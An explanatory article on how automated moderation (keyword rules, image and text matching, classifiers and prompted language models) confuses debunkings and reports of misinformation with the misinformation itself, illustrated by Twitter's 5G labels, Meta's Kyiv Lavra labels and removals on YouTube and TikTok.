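# Telling discussion of misinformation apart from misinformation in automated moderation

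## What it means to mention a false claim without making it

Automated moderation uses software to find posts that break a platform's rules and then remove them, label them or show them to fewer people. Social media companies use it because they receive far more posts than their staff could read. Misinformation, such as false claims about vaccines or elections, is one of its targets. But people who want to correct a false claim usually have to repeat it, as do reporters covering the politician who made it and parents asking whether it is true. Software that searches for the claim will find all of their posts along with those from people who believe it.

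### Use and mention

Philosophers of language distinguish using a word to talk about what it stands for from mentioning it, which means talking about the word itself. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) give the example that "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has 7 letters" and "Dan said 'Bananas'" mention it. The sentence about Dan matters most for moderation because it repeats someone's words without adopting them.

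Most people immediately see the difference between using a word and mentioning it, but it is hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) goes through some obvious attempts. One is that a word is mentioned when it stands in quotation marks, but nobody pronounces quotation marks when saying "My name is Donald". Another is that a mentioned word is used to refer to itself, but then a speaker has to use a word to mention it, which is at least puzzling.

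The computer scientist Shomir Wilson (2010) defined mention in *Distinguishing Use and Mention in Natural Language*, and Gligorić and colleagues still rely on his definition. A token t, meaning a particular occurrence of a word or run of words in a sentence, is an instance of mention if it "refers to a property of the token t". Wilson's later version, in *A Computational Theory of the Use-Mention Distinction in Natural Language* (2011), requires only that the writer produce the words to draw attention to such a property. The property can be the words' spelling, pronunciation or original source, so quotation can count as mention.

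*The Creation of a Corpus of English Metalanguage* (Wilson, 2012) uses a substitution test because a brief attempt to train annotators to apply the definition failed. The test is to replace the suspect words with "that word", "that name" or "that sentence" and see whether the meaning survives. "'The vaccine alters your DNA' is a myth" becomes "That sentence is a myth", which keeps the meaning, so the words were mentioned. "The vaccine alters your DNA and nobody told you" becomes "That sentence and nobody told you", which makes no sense, so the words were used.

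The modern distinction between using and mentioning words comes from mathematical logic. Alfred Tarski in 1933 and W. V. Quine in 1940 both described a view on which a quotation works like a single name, whose parts have no meaning of their own. Quine later compared replacing a name inside a quotation to replacing "cat" inside "cattle". This view suits formal languages, but everyday speech is looser. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example "Quine said that quotation 'has a certain anomalous feature'". The quoted words report Quine's wording and also function as an ordinary part of the sentence, so the writer both uses and mentions them.

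Sperber and Wilson (1981) applied the idea to irony in *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*. (This is Deirdre Wilson, not the Wilson of the definition.) In *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984) summarise the theory, in which an ironic speaker mentions the literal meaning of a sentence and expresses an attitude toward it. The theory predicts that irony needs something earlier to echo. If readers have never heard of a conspiracy theory, they miss a joke about it or, worse, take the joke literally.

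Computer scientists have come late to the distinction between mentioning a claim and making it. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) treats quotation as a kind of metalanguage (language about language) and says that researchers still haven't studied enough how language models handle it.

Moderation needs a broader definition of mention than Wilson's. His strict definition excludes paraphrases such as "Baljeet said the cat is on the mat", because the sentence may not contain any of Baljeet's exact words. But people who argue about vaccines paraphrase constantly. So for moderation, *use* means stating a claim as one's own, and *mention* means referring to a claim, or to its wording, without thereby stating it.

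Software cannot rely on quotation marks alone to detect a mention. Gligorić and colleagues point out that people writing informally online often leave them off. Even careful writers use them for several purposes. In a pilot study, Wilson examined 1,339 Wikipedia sentences containing quotation marks, italics or bold type, and only 171 contained mentioned language. Wilson avoided discussion boards as a source because their users apply such markings too erratically.

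### A mention can still endorse

The sentence "He says vaccines alter DNA, and he is right" mentions a false claim and then endorses it. A rule that exempted all mentions of false claims would therefore allow it.

The rule leaves out *stance*, the attitude a post takes to a claim, which can be supporting, opposing, questioning or neutral. Counterspeech opposes hateful or false speech, often by repeating part of it, and debunking is counterspeech that explains why a claim is false. Both combine a mention with an opposing stance, which other mentions lack.

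A post can also endorse a claim without saying outright that it is true. A Facebook post from April 2021 read "Moderna chief medical officer admits: mRNA alters DNA". Grammatically, this is a report of what somebody said, but "admits" implies that the claim is true. The report was also false. O'Rourke (2021) explains in *No, Moderna's chief medical officer didn't say mRNA alters DNA* that the officer had given a talk in 2017 about mRNA and a possible flu vaccine, and had not made that claim.

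Researchers can also have trouble telling use from mention. Gligorić and colleagues pair real misinformation posts with rebuttals, and count the posts as uses and the rebuttals as mentions. One of the posts they list as a use reports that South Africa's chief justice had called the vaccine a plot to alter DNA, then refers to "these delusions". Its writer seems to be deploring the claim. Such a post doesn't fit naturally into a scheme whose only categories are posts that make false claims and rebuttals that mention them.

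### Six posts about one vaccine

The claim that a COVID-19 vaccine alters the recipient's DNA is a good test case because it is popular and clearly false. Full Fact's *Covid-19 vaccines don't alter your DNA* rejects it for both mRNA and viral vector vaccines. A more recent Russian news report, *Учёные проверили мРНК-вакцины «от и до»* (Antipov, 2026), covers a review in *The Lancet* that reaches the same conclusion for mRNA vaccines. The mRNA gives cells a temporary instruction to build a harmless piece of the virus, then breaks down and leaves the body.

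Here are six invented posts that all contain the claim, word for word.

| Kind of post | Text | Use or mention | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The covid vaccine alters your DNA. Keep it away from your kids. | Use | Supporting |
| Debunking | People keep saying the covid vaccine alters your DNA. It doesn't. The mRNA breaks down and your body clears it. | Mention | Opposing |
| News report | Council candidate tells voters the covid vaccine alters your DNA | Mention | Neutral |
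| Sincere question | Is it true that the covid vaccine alters your DNA? Mine is on Friday and I'm nervous. | Mention | Questioning |
| Joke | The covid vaccine alters your DNA. Day three and I can understand pigeons. | Use on the surface, mention on Sperber and Wilson's account | Opposing, probably |
| Quotation without comment | "The covid vaccine alters your DNA." (speaker at last night's rally) | Mention | Unclear |

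Suppose a platform prohibits posting false claims about vaccines. The rule plausibly covers the assertion, and hardly anyone would want it to cover the debunking. People are more likely to disagree about the news report. It is accurate, because the candidate did tell voters that, but many people will see only the headline, which includes no correction. The nervous question seems harmless when asked once, but less so when an account with a large following asks it every day and ignores the answers. Whether the rule should cover the joke depends on whether readers understand that it is one.

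A quotation posted without comment is the hardest case, because the speaker's admirers, a journalist and an appalled neighbour could all post the same text.

How people settle these cases depends largely on what they think the rule is for. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* finds that most platform policies on abuse depend on the speaker's state of mind, while some approaches, especially to misinformation, prioritise observable harm. Under a rule based on intent, the appalled neighbour may post the quotation but the admirer may not. A rule based on harm treats both posts the same way, because readers see the same words. Some platforms exempt reporting and condemnation in their rules, but a moderator or a program still has to recognise which posts qualify.

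### How four kinds of system would handle them

**Word rules** flag any post containing listed words or phrases. A rule that looks for "vaccine alters your DNA" flags all six posts, and no choice of phrase will separate the assertion from the quotation, because the quotation contains the claim verbatim. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) tests this problem with slurs in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in Roman letters. Each of 72 pairs puts the same slur into two sentences, one that uses it against a woman and one that condemns or reports its use. A rule that flags every slur gets exactly half of the sentences right, no better than guessing. Adding exceptions for words like "false" or "wrong" helps somewhat. A small model with six cues for negation, condemnation and reporting got 75% right. But such exceptions would also release "They say it's false that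 the covid vaccine alters your DNA. Of course they do," which implies that the claim is true.

**Matching** starts from an item that fact-checkers have already judged false, finds posts that resemble it, and gives them the same label. For example, Full Fact rated this claim false under Facebook's fact-checking scheme in *Facebook video on unvaccinated people makes incorrect claims about DNA*. If the judged item is the assertion, a strict matcher catches only copies of it. A looser matcher also catches the quotation and the joke, and a still looser one catches the question, the headline and the debunking. Resemblance is a poor guide because good rebuttals resemble their targets. In 1,826 pairs of harmful posts and replies, Gligorić and colleagues found that the longest run of text shared by each pair averaged 3.44 words. The problem is worse for video and images, because a rebuttal may include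 the original clip.

**Trained classifiers** learn from posts that people have labelled as violating or acceptable, and then score new ones. If the acceptable examples were mostly about football and recipes, "vaccine" and "DNA" become strong signs of a violation, and all six posts score high. If they include many debunkings, the classifier learns to treat "it doesn't" as a sign that a post is acceptable, but the bare quotation still contains no such cue. *The unappreciated role of intent* describes how training also reduces a writer's intent to a simple label such as "hate speech" or "not hate speech". Its example is ToxicBERT, a classifier that flags "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat.

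However, some classifiers err by missing slurs rather than by flagging people who object to them. The best one that Yadav and Bhardwaj trained classified both sentences correctly in about four out of five pairs. It flagged none of the 72 sentences that condemned or reported a slur, but missed 14 of the 72 that used one.

**Language models given a policy prompt** receive the written rule together with the post and return a judgement. This is the only one of the four designs that lets the operator state the distinction directly, for example as "flag posts whose author presents the claim as true". Under that rule, a capable model should flag the assertion and pass the debunking, the headline and the question. It will probably also judge the post about pigeons correctly. If the rule is instead "flag posts that contain false claims about vaccines", the same model has grounds to flag all six. A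 frontier language model made no mistakes on Yadav and Bhardwaj's test, but that test uses short sentences built from templates, which are much tidier than real posts. When Gligorić and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024, it still called about one rebuttal in ten misinformation. The bare quotation stays hard for any model that sees only the text, because the text doesn't show whether the person posting it presents the claim as true.

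### Counting the errors

Three measures describe how often moderation systems go wrong. The *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable posts that a system wrongly flags. The *false negative rate* is the share of violating posts that it misses. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that violate the rule. A system can always improve one of these by worsening another. For example, a system that flags every post has a false negative rate of 0% and a false positive rate of 100%.

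All three are averages, which can hide a lot. For example, in a set of 1,000 posts about vaccines, 100 might assert the false claim, 20 might debunk it, and the other 880 might be about queues, sore arms and opening hours.

| Kind of post | Posts | Flagged | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Debunkings | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Everything else | 880 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 115 | 25 |

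The system classifies about 97.5% of the posts correctly. Its false negative rate is 5%, its false positive rate is 20 out of 900, or about 2%, and its precision is 95 out of 115, or about 83%. These figures look good, but the system flags 12 of the 20 debunkings, a false positive rate of 60%. Debunkings are so rare in this sample that they barely affect the overall figures.

Debunkings are not always rare. Suppose the claim goes viral and people rush to correct it, so that 300 of the 900 acceptable posts are now debunkings. The software treats each kind of post as before, but it now wrongly flags 180 debunkings and about five other posts. The overall false positive rate rises from 2% to about 21%, and precision falls from 83% to 34%, so about two of every three flags are mistakes. Testing the software on an ordinary week's posts would not have revealed this problem.

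One remedy is to report the false positive rate on debunkings separately. Another is to test in pairs, as Yadav and Bhardwaj do, and give credit only when a system labels both the use and the matching mention correctly. On their full set of 416 sentences, two of their models looked about equally good, with 83% and 85% of labels correct, but they got 59% and 71% of the pairs right.

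## Fact-check labels applied automatically by Twitter and Meta

A fact-check label is a notice on a post that warns readers about a false claim and links to a correction. People write the corrections, but software decides where most of the labels go. In June 2020 Twitter's software put coronavirus labels on jokes about scuba diving. Six years later Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, labelled true reports of a Russian strike on a monastery in Kyiv as false. Twitter's mistake seems to have come from a rule that labelled posts containing certain words. Meta's software applies fact-checkers' verdicts to other posts that match the ones they checked, but Meta has not said which part of its system failed.

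### Twitter and the word "oxygen"

In 2020, some people in Britain burned phone masts because of a rumour that 5G, the new generation of mobile phone networks, caused COVID-19. According to Gizmodo (2020), Twitter began labelling tweets that connected 5G with COVID-19. The label, a prompt to get the facts about COVID-19, linked to a page titled "No, 5G isn't causing coronavirus".

On Friday 26 June, users noticed the label on tweets that had nothing to do with the rumour. Lange reported in *Twitter is now flagging the use of 'oxygen' and 'frequency'* that any tweet containing both "oxygen" and "frequency" got the label, while Gizmodo listed "5G" as a third trigger. People started competing to write the silliest tweet that would get a label. The commentator Tim Pool suggested a diver's complaint that "the frequency of my breathing cost me too much oxygen". Another user wrote "5G can be used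 to stream Oxygen, the channel for Women".

The trigger words probably came from a version of the rumour in which 5G is a dangerous frequency that sucks oxygen out of the air. Lange mentions a petition with over 114,000 signatures that warned of "60 megahertz waves" sucking oxygen out of people's lungs. Twitter did not confirm the connection, and neither description of the rule quite fits the evidence. The defence technology writer Kelsey Atherton tweeted that moderation by algorithm lets companies "suck the oxygen out of efforts at reform & regulation", and added that the problem "has no bearing on 5G". Twitter labelled that tweet too, although it doesn't contain the word "frequency". Perhaps any two of the three words were enough, or Twitter may have used a classifier that had learned to associate them with the rumour.

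Twitter stopped labelling these tweets later that day. On Saturday it apologised and admitted that some of the labelled tweets had not contained potentially misleading content about 5G and COVID-19. A spokeswoman told the news site Motherboard that the company had chosen to over-label out of caution. Twitter had accepted more false positives in exchange for fewer false negatives. This trade-off is easier to defend for labels than for removals, because the tweet stays up and the link leads to accurate information. Someone debunking the rumour might welcome the link, but readers who see a warning may well assume that the tweet above it is wrong.

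Twitter also said that it aimed to show fewer labels on "unrelated tweets". That would help the divers, but it wouldn't help people who argue against the rumour, because their tweets are related to it. Here are three invented examples:

- A 5G frequency sucks the oxygen out of your blood.
- No 5G frequency sucks the oxygen out of your blood.
- Who told you that a 5G frequency sucks the oxygen out of your blood?

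A rule that checks for "5G", "frequency" and "oxygen" finds all three words in all three tweets, so it treats them alike. Each tweet's stance depends on how the words fit together, which the rule ignores. The rule would also miss a tweet that worded the rumour differently, such as one warning that 60 megahertz waves suck the air from our lungs.

### The burning cathedral in Kyiv

On the night of 14 to 15 June 2026, Russia fired drones and missiles at Kyiv, and the cathedral of the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, an eleventh-century monastery, caught fire. Ukraine's security service said a Russian drone had hit it. Russian authorities blamed an American-made Patriot missile.

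Some pro-Russian social media users claimed instead that Ukraine had staged the attack, as Paternoster and Thomas reported in *AI images falsely claim Kyiv monastery strike was staged* (2026). As evidence, the users cited two pictures of men with cameras near the cathedral, supposedly photographers who had known about the strike in advance. Paternoster and Thomas ran both pictures through OpenAI's image verification tool, which found an invisible watermark that OpenAI's image generators add to their output. The pictures also showed the cathedral's brown roof as green.

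Agence France-Presse (AFP), which fact-checks for Meta, examined the same two pictures and a third, which shows flames between the cathedral's domes at night. The third picture also appears to carry the watermark, so someone probably generated or edited it with AI. The Kyiv Independent's *How one questionable photo fueled confusion over Russia's attack on Kyiv Lavra* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

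But this picture had a more complicated history than the other two. Metropolitan Yevstratii Zoria, a spokesperson for the Orthodox Church of Ukraine, had posted it during the attack. He no longer remembers who sent it to him. Ukrainian media republished it widely. Pro-Kremlin accounts also circulated it, claiming that photographers had been waiting to take it. The picture therefore illustrated both true reports that the cathedral was burning and a false story about who was responsible.

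Facebook and Instagram first restricted posts that contained this third picture. On 25 June, Instagram flagged a Kyiv Independent post that used it. Labels then appeared on posts with authentic photographs and accurate text about the fire. In *How do social media platforms fact-check content, and is it working?* (2026), the Australian broadcaster SBS describes the case of Nataliia Shknieieva, who lives in Sydney. She shared the news of the strike on Facebook and soon received a notice that a fact-checker had found the post false. Other Ukrainians in Australia received similar notices.

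The labels cited AFP's fact-check. Meta also penalized the labelled posts by ranking them lower in people's feeds, no longer recommending them and, in some cases, stopping their publishers from earning money from them. Some users suspected a deliberate campaign. Serhii Shumylo, an associate professor in Ukraine, asked on Facebook whether the company was afraid of the truth about Russian war crimes. A Meta spokesperson told The Kyiv Independent that the company had applied the ratings wrongly because of a "technical error" and had removed them.

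Most of the affected posts stated, truthfully, that the monastery had burned after a Russian attack. They didn't debunk or otherwise mention the fact-checked claim. The case still matters for debunking because Meta attached a verdict on one claim to posts that made a different one, often the opposite one.

Nobody outside Meta knows how that happened. The labels on posts with the third picture can be explained without a malfunction, because AFP had included that picture in its fact-check and matching is meant to find copies. The labels on authentic photographs are harder to explain. The image matcher may have wrongly matched real photographs of burning domes to the apparently fake one. Software that compares text may have linked posts because they described the same fire. Or someone may have attached AFP's rating to the wrong item in a database, and the matching may then have worked correctly.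 All three explanations are guesses, and Meta's phrase "technical error" fits each of them.

### How Meta matches posts

Meta described its matching systems in some detail in 2020 and has automated more of its moderation since then. It uses matching mainly because of the volume of content. According to Meta's *Using AI to detect COVID-19 misinformation and exploitative content* (2020), the company put warning labels on about 50 million pieces of content about COVID-19 in April 2020, based on about 7,500 articles by fact-checkers, an average of more than 6,000 labels per article.

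Once a fact-checker has rated an image as false, it goes into a database. A neural network called SimSearchNet then converts the image into a short list of numbers, called a code. Meta trained the network to give near-copies of an image similar codes. The system also computes a code for every image uploaded to Facebook or Instagram, billions a day, and compares it with the codes in the database. If two codes are close enough, the system treats the upload as a copy and labels it. Meta's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020) introduced a later version of the network that copes better with crops, blurs and screenshots.

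A program that compares only pictures can wrongly match a harmless image to one containing misinformation. Meta showed an example with two copies of a graphic that made a false statement about the virus, and a third, almost identical graphic whose banner contained no misinformation. The later version of the program therefore also reads any text in an image and uses it to verify the match.

Two further tools look for posts that repeat a claim in a new form. ObjectDNA focuses on the key objects in an image and ignores the background, so it can find a piece of a known fake in an otherwise different picture. For text, Meta used sentence embeddings, numerical codes for the meaning of a sentence. Its embedding model, LASER, covers many languages and should give similar codes to sentences with similar meanings, whichever language they are in. Meta gives "masks are dangerous" and "face coverings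 are not safe" as an example of two captions that make the same claim.

In these accounts, Meta trusted the image matcher more than the other tools. Meta automatically labeled near-copies of a false image, but when the software found a new variation of a claim, Meta could send it to fact-checkers, who decided for themselves.

Suppose someone debunks one of the fake pictures of photographers in Kyiv by posting it with "AI FAKE" stamped across one corner and a caption about the green roof. Meta trained its image matcher to disregard small alterations, so it would still match the post to the fake. If the debunker instead pastes the fake next to a real photograph of the cathedral, the overall image changes more, but ObjectDNA could still pick out the men and their tripod. Making these tools better at finding disguised copies therefore also makes them better at finding debunkings that show the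 fake.

Meta counts a post as "near-identical" to a rated one if it has only minor variations in formatting or overlay text and "conveys the same debunked claim". The stamp is overlay text, but it reverses the claim. Reading the text in the image might help distinguish the two posts. A program can easily measure that two images differ by a few letters in one corner, but working out that those letters reject the claim is much harder.

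Meta may ignore the caption when it automatically applies a fact-check rating to matching posts. Fact-checkers tell Meta where the false information is. If they rate only a video, Meta applies the rating to every post with the same or nearly the same video, whatever the caption says. If they rate the video and caption together, both have to match. These rules and the definition of "near-identical" come from *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*, a 2025 decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation.

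A debunker who reposts the video with a new caption therefore avoids a label in the second case but not in the first. The same rule may explain the first labels in Kyiv. If AFP's rating covered the third picture alone, an accurate caption about the strike would have made no difference.

### Sentences that differ by "not"

Written claims raise the same problem, because a single word can turn a claim into its denial. To compare two sentences, a program usually calculates the cosine similarity of their codes. If the codes are the lists of numbers u and v, this is

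cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u. Two codes that point in the same direction score 1, and two unrelated codes score about 0. The operator picks a threshold, and the program treats pairs that score above it as matches.

The simplest code has one entry for each word in the language, set to 1 if the sentence contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. "The covid vaccine alters your DNA" has six words. Its denial, "The covid vaccine never alters your DNA", has the same six and one more, so the two score as nearly identical, with a similarity of 6/√(6 × 7), or about 0.93. "Pfizer's jab rewrites human genes" makes much the same claim as the first sentence but shares no words with it, so it scores 0.

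Modern sentence embeddings are far better at recognizing paraphrases because researchers train them on sentences that mean the same thing in different words. It is less clear that they separate a claim from its denial. To do that, an embedding has to change a lot when someone adds "never" and hardly at all when someone replaces "vaccine" with "jab". In Meta's own example, removing "not" from "face coverings are not safe" reverses its meaning, so the sentence no longer belongs with "masks are dangerous".

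Research on claim matching has mostly addressed other difficulties. In *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* (2021), Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues collected published fact-checks, posts from public WhatsApp groups, and messages sent to WhatsApp tiplines, which are phone numbers to which people can forward rumours for checking. They asked annotators to judge how similar the claims were in 2,343 pairs in English, Hindi, Bengali, Malayalam and Tamil. The researchers then tested how well a threshold on cosine similarity could reproduce the annotators' judgements.

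They scored each model by F1, which combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of true matches that a model finds. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), and a perfect model scores 1. Their own embedding model, with a threshold of 0.90, scored 0.73 across all five languages. It scored 0.88 in English and 0.57 in Tamil.

Kazemi and colleagues inspected 89 of the model's errors by hand and found 65 missed matches and 24 false ones. In 16 of the false matches, the two messages shared some claims but not others. This kind of error is relevant because a debunking also repeats its target's claim, then adds that the claim is false. But the researchers did not test pairs that differ only by a negation, so their results can't show how often the model matches a claim to its own denial. That such matches occur remains a plausible inference from how embeddings work.

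Kazemi and colleagues also probably would not count such a pair as an error, because they define two messages as a match if a single fact-check could serve both. The same article about vaccines and DNA could serve someone who believes the claim, someone who doubts it and someone who wants to argue against it. That suits a tipline, where a person who sends in a nervous question should get the same article as a person who forwards the rumour.

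Platforms go wrong when they treat a match with a fact-check as proof that a post is misinformation. A match shows only that the fact-check is relevant to the post. Before punishing the post, the platform would also need to know whether it supports or disputes the claim, which a similarity score doesn't measure. The tipline system was more careful, even though it punished nobody. It grouped messages automatically only when they scored above 0.95, and offered weaker matches to fact-checkers to confirm or reject.

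### One wrong entry in the database

In the examples so far, the item in the database was false. If someone adds an item by mistake, matching repeats that mistake on every copy. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes such a case. It concerned Meta's rule against dangerous organisations, not misinformation, but the technique is similar.

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with a caption that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". Meta removed the post sixteen months later because a reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a database of material linked to criminal organisations, and software was removing copies. Meta said that two reviewers had to agree before an image could enter the database, but this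 safeguard evidently failed.

The user appealed, but Meta's reviewers upheld the removal under a different rule, the one against inciting violence. Meta later said that both decisions were wrong. Of the 215 users who appealed against removals of the cartoon, 210 won (about 98%). Meta found each time that the image broke no rule, yet the image stayed in the database, so the software could keep removing it.

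The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but nobody had removed the entry when the Oversight Board took up the case a month later. Meta then restored all the copies, including those whose owners had never appealed. Meta barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals.

In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta promised several fixes, including wider use of a "circuit breaker" that suspends a database entry after a small number of successful appeals so that reviewers can look at it again. Meta also described databases of harmless images that the software should ignore. Adding a well-known debunking graphic to one of these would protect every copy of it, but wouldn't help anyone who makes a new debunking or distinguish between two posts that use the same picture for opposite purposes.

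Meta refused to publish error rates for its matching databases, arguing that they would give an incomplete picture because later steps can correct earlier mistakes. This is a reasonable point about any single figure, but without error rates, outsiders can't tell how often matching goes wrong, either overall or on debunkings. They learn about individual failures when a newspaper loses its reach or the Board picks a case.

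### Labels that did not carry over

Strict matching can miss misinformation. In March 2025, Philippine authorities arrested the former president, Rodrigo Duterte, and sent him to the International Criminal Court in the Netherlands. Videos that appeared to show a rally in the Netherlands supporting him soon went viral on Facebook. The footage came from a protest in Serbia, which Meta's *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants* (2025) says appears to have been against corruption. Somebody had added the sound of a crowd chanting "Duterte!"

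Fact-checkers in the Philippines rated several of these videos false. One version also included "Bayan Ko", a patriotic song, which made it different enough that Meta's software did not apply the rating to it. The original post of this version got about 100,000 views. One of Meta's classifiers had flagged it as possible misinformation, and Meta temporarily showed it lower in feeds outside the United States. Meta also put it in the queue for fact-checkers, but they had too many posts to review and never reached it.

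Meta told the Oversight Board that it deliberately copies a rating only to identical or near-identical posts, because small differences in phrasing can decide whether a claim is true. The Board thought the video should have counted as near-identical, because the song had not changed the false claim.

However, the Board saw why Meta might hesitate to loosen the matching. If the software ignored differences in sound, it could also label videos in which someone talks over the footage to explain that it comes from Serbia. Adding a patriotic song and adding a debunker's commentary both change the audio and leave the pictures alone, so software that measures only the size of the change can label both videos or neither. To label only the first, it would have to determine what the new audio says about the claim.

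A case similar to that of the Duterte video arose in June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, when a Facebook page posted a video of devastated buildings and presented it as live footage from Haifa. The Oversight Board (2026) found that it closely resembled a TikTok video that AFP had identified as false and AI-generated. The Facebook video got more than 700,000 views. Commenters pointed out that it was AI-generated, and six users reported it, but Meta did not review it.

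To catch more of these copies, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta keep its definition of "near-identical" and build a separate queue for posts that resemble something already rated, so that fact-checkers can decide which ones repeat the claim. People can tell a supporter's video from a debunker's, so this would protect debunkings better than loosening the definition would. It would also add work for fact-checkers who had been unable to get through the existing queue, which drops unreviewed posts after seven days.

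## Rules that exempt debunking and reporting, and posts removed despite them

Matching software cannot distinguish a debunker's video from a supporter's, but the written rules of YouTube, TikTok and Meta do. All three have context exemptions, which allow otherwise banned material in posts that report, teach or condemn. Yet in one case at each company between 2021 and 2026, the company removed a post that its exemption should have protected, rejected the appeal, and restored the post only after the case drew outside attention.

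### What YouTube asks for

YouTube calls its exemption EDSA, short for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic. YouTube first checks whether a video breaks a rule and, if so, then checks whether it contains enough context to stay up anyway. A video that debunks a banned claim may therefore count as a violation until someone considers the context. YouTube also warns creators that adding context doesn't guarantee an exemption.

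Creators can help a video stay up on YouTube by adding context. Basic facts, such as who appears in the video and where the events took place, matter most for violent footage. Creators can also tell viewers not to copy a dangerous stunt. For false claims, YouTube's examples all include someone opposing the claim. A video in which one person says that vaccines contain microchips is more likely to stay up if a critic in the same video says that this is false.

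Those examples leave it unclear whether neutral reporting is exempt. In 2024, Google, which owns YouTube, said that it might make exceptions to its misinformation rules for videos that aim to condemn, dispute or satirise a false claim. A newsreader who plays a candidate's false claim without comment does none of these things.

YouTube partly closed this gap in December 2025, when it extended the exemption in its misinformation and other policies to material of public interest, such as parliamentary proceedings and campaign speeches (Naidu, 2025, *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*). YouTube now also mentions people who dispute health guidance at a public hearing. This part of the exemption depends on the occasion rather than the video's stance, so a recording of a politician telling a rally that vaccines alter DNA could stay up even if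 nobody in it objects.

Where the context appears also matters. YouTube considers context in a video's images, audio, title and description. It may ignore context in tags, the channel's description or comments (even pinned ones), because viewers often don't see those. For the most dangerous material, including hate speech and graphic violence, the context must be in the images or audio, because a video can lose its description when it is embedded on another website. YouTube's examples of such material don't include misinformation, so a clear title may be enough, though YouTube still advises creators to put the context in the video itself.

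YouTube no longer specifies that a person assesses each case. In April 2026, it said that "our content reviewers" did this. By July the sentence began "We assess", which may be only a change of style.

### TikTok, Meta and the rules that have gone

In a 2025 submission to Jersey's parliament, TikTok listed public interest exceptions for documentary, educational, medical and scientific, counterspeech, satirical and artistic content. The list is similar to YouTube's but more favorable to debunkers, because it names counterspeech separately. TikTok may still add a warning to an exempted video. It may also keep the video out of the For You feed, the recommended videos where users spend most of their time, so a debunking can stay on TikTok but reach very few people.

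Meta's best-documented exemption is in its rule on dangerous organisations, which lets users mention a banned group to report on it, condemn it or discuss it neutrally. However, Meta has required users to make their intent clear and has removed posts by default when it was unclear. For claims that fact-checkers have rated, Facebook's treatment of a debunking post depends more on whether the rating covers the caption or only the picture.

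YouTube has dropped some of the misinformation rules that made these exemptions necessary. It introduced a medical misinformation policy in 2020 and later acted against channels that said the US presidential election had been stolen. It stopped removing false claims about that election in 2023 and dropped its remaining COVID-specific rules at the end of 2024. TechYes' *Youtube covid election misinformation reversal* quotes the company's complaint that it is "unacceptable and wrong" for any government to dictate its moderation. *YouTube now allows more harmful misinformation on its platform* (Fielding, 2025) reports that YouTube also loosened its enforcement. Even so, the microchip example suggests that some false claims about vaccines still break YouTube's rules.

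Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 but kept it in the EU. According to Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), pages that repeatedly share content rated false still lose distribution there.

TikTok bans a longer list of claims, which, according to its *Report March 2026* (2026), includes misleading statements about vaccines, denial of climate change and false information about how to vote. TikTok removes such posts "regardless of intent", even when the user believes the claim. It also keeps unverified claims about emergencies out of the For You feed. Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026) records TikTok's announcement that new guidelines would replace these on 24 September 2026.

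Dropping a rule against a claim protects debunkers, but crudely, because it lets everyone repeat the claim. A video about misinformation can still break other rules.

### A scientist and a fact-checker

In August 2021 a scientist who streams on YouTube as Scientist Mel posted a two-hour episode that debunked claims by opponents of vaccines and masks. YouTube gave the channel a strike, a formal penalty for breaking its rules. Mel appealed, and YouTube replied that it had "reviewed your content carefully" and that the video violated its medical misinformation policy.

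Mel complained on Twitter, and the case began to attract attention. YouTube restored the video and apologised on 28 August, three days after Mel's first public complaint. Techdirt's *Impossibility Of Content Moderation* (2021) suggests that a hurried reviewer may have skimmed the two-hour video and come across the conspiracy theories. That is plausible, because someone who watches only a few minutes of a long debunking may see the claim but not the rebuttal. But software could have made the same mistake, and YouTube never said whether a person or a program had issued the strike or rejected the appeal. Mel doubted that anyone was watching the videos.

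TikTok was slightly more forthcoming in 2026, when it removed a video by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact that gave advice on how to avoid misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok cited its rule against violent and criminal behaviour, which bans threats and the glorification of violence. It did not accuse Full Fact of spreading misinformation.

Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) reports that TikTok rejected the appeal without a meaningful explanation. TikTok lifted the strike only after Full Fact completed a quiz on the guidelines, but the video stayed down. After Full Fact published its complaint on 2 April, TikTok reinstated the video and called the removal a moderation error.

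TikTok told Full Fact that automated systems had identified the supposed violation, which leaves open whether software or a person decided to remove the video. In its *Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing about its American service, TikTok says that software screens every post. The software removes posts automatically when its confidence is high, mostly in clear-cut cases such as nudity, and sends other suspicious posts to human moderators. If TikTok handled the British video in the same way, either the software had high confidence in a wrong result, or a moderator agreed with that result. TikTok also says that people decide appeals. Full Fact asked whether a person had ever reviewed its video but had received no answer when it published its complaint.

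Full Fact suspects that the system reacted to keywords or to the video's theme. That guess would explain the choice of rule, because advice about false stories from a war has to mention the war, and a program built to detect violence would not necessarily check whether a speaker is correcting a rumour. TikTok's exceptions for educational material and counterspeech apply to its other rules too, so they should have protected the video whichever rule TikTok thought it broke.

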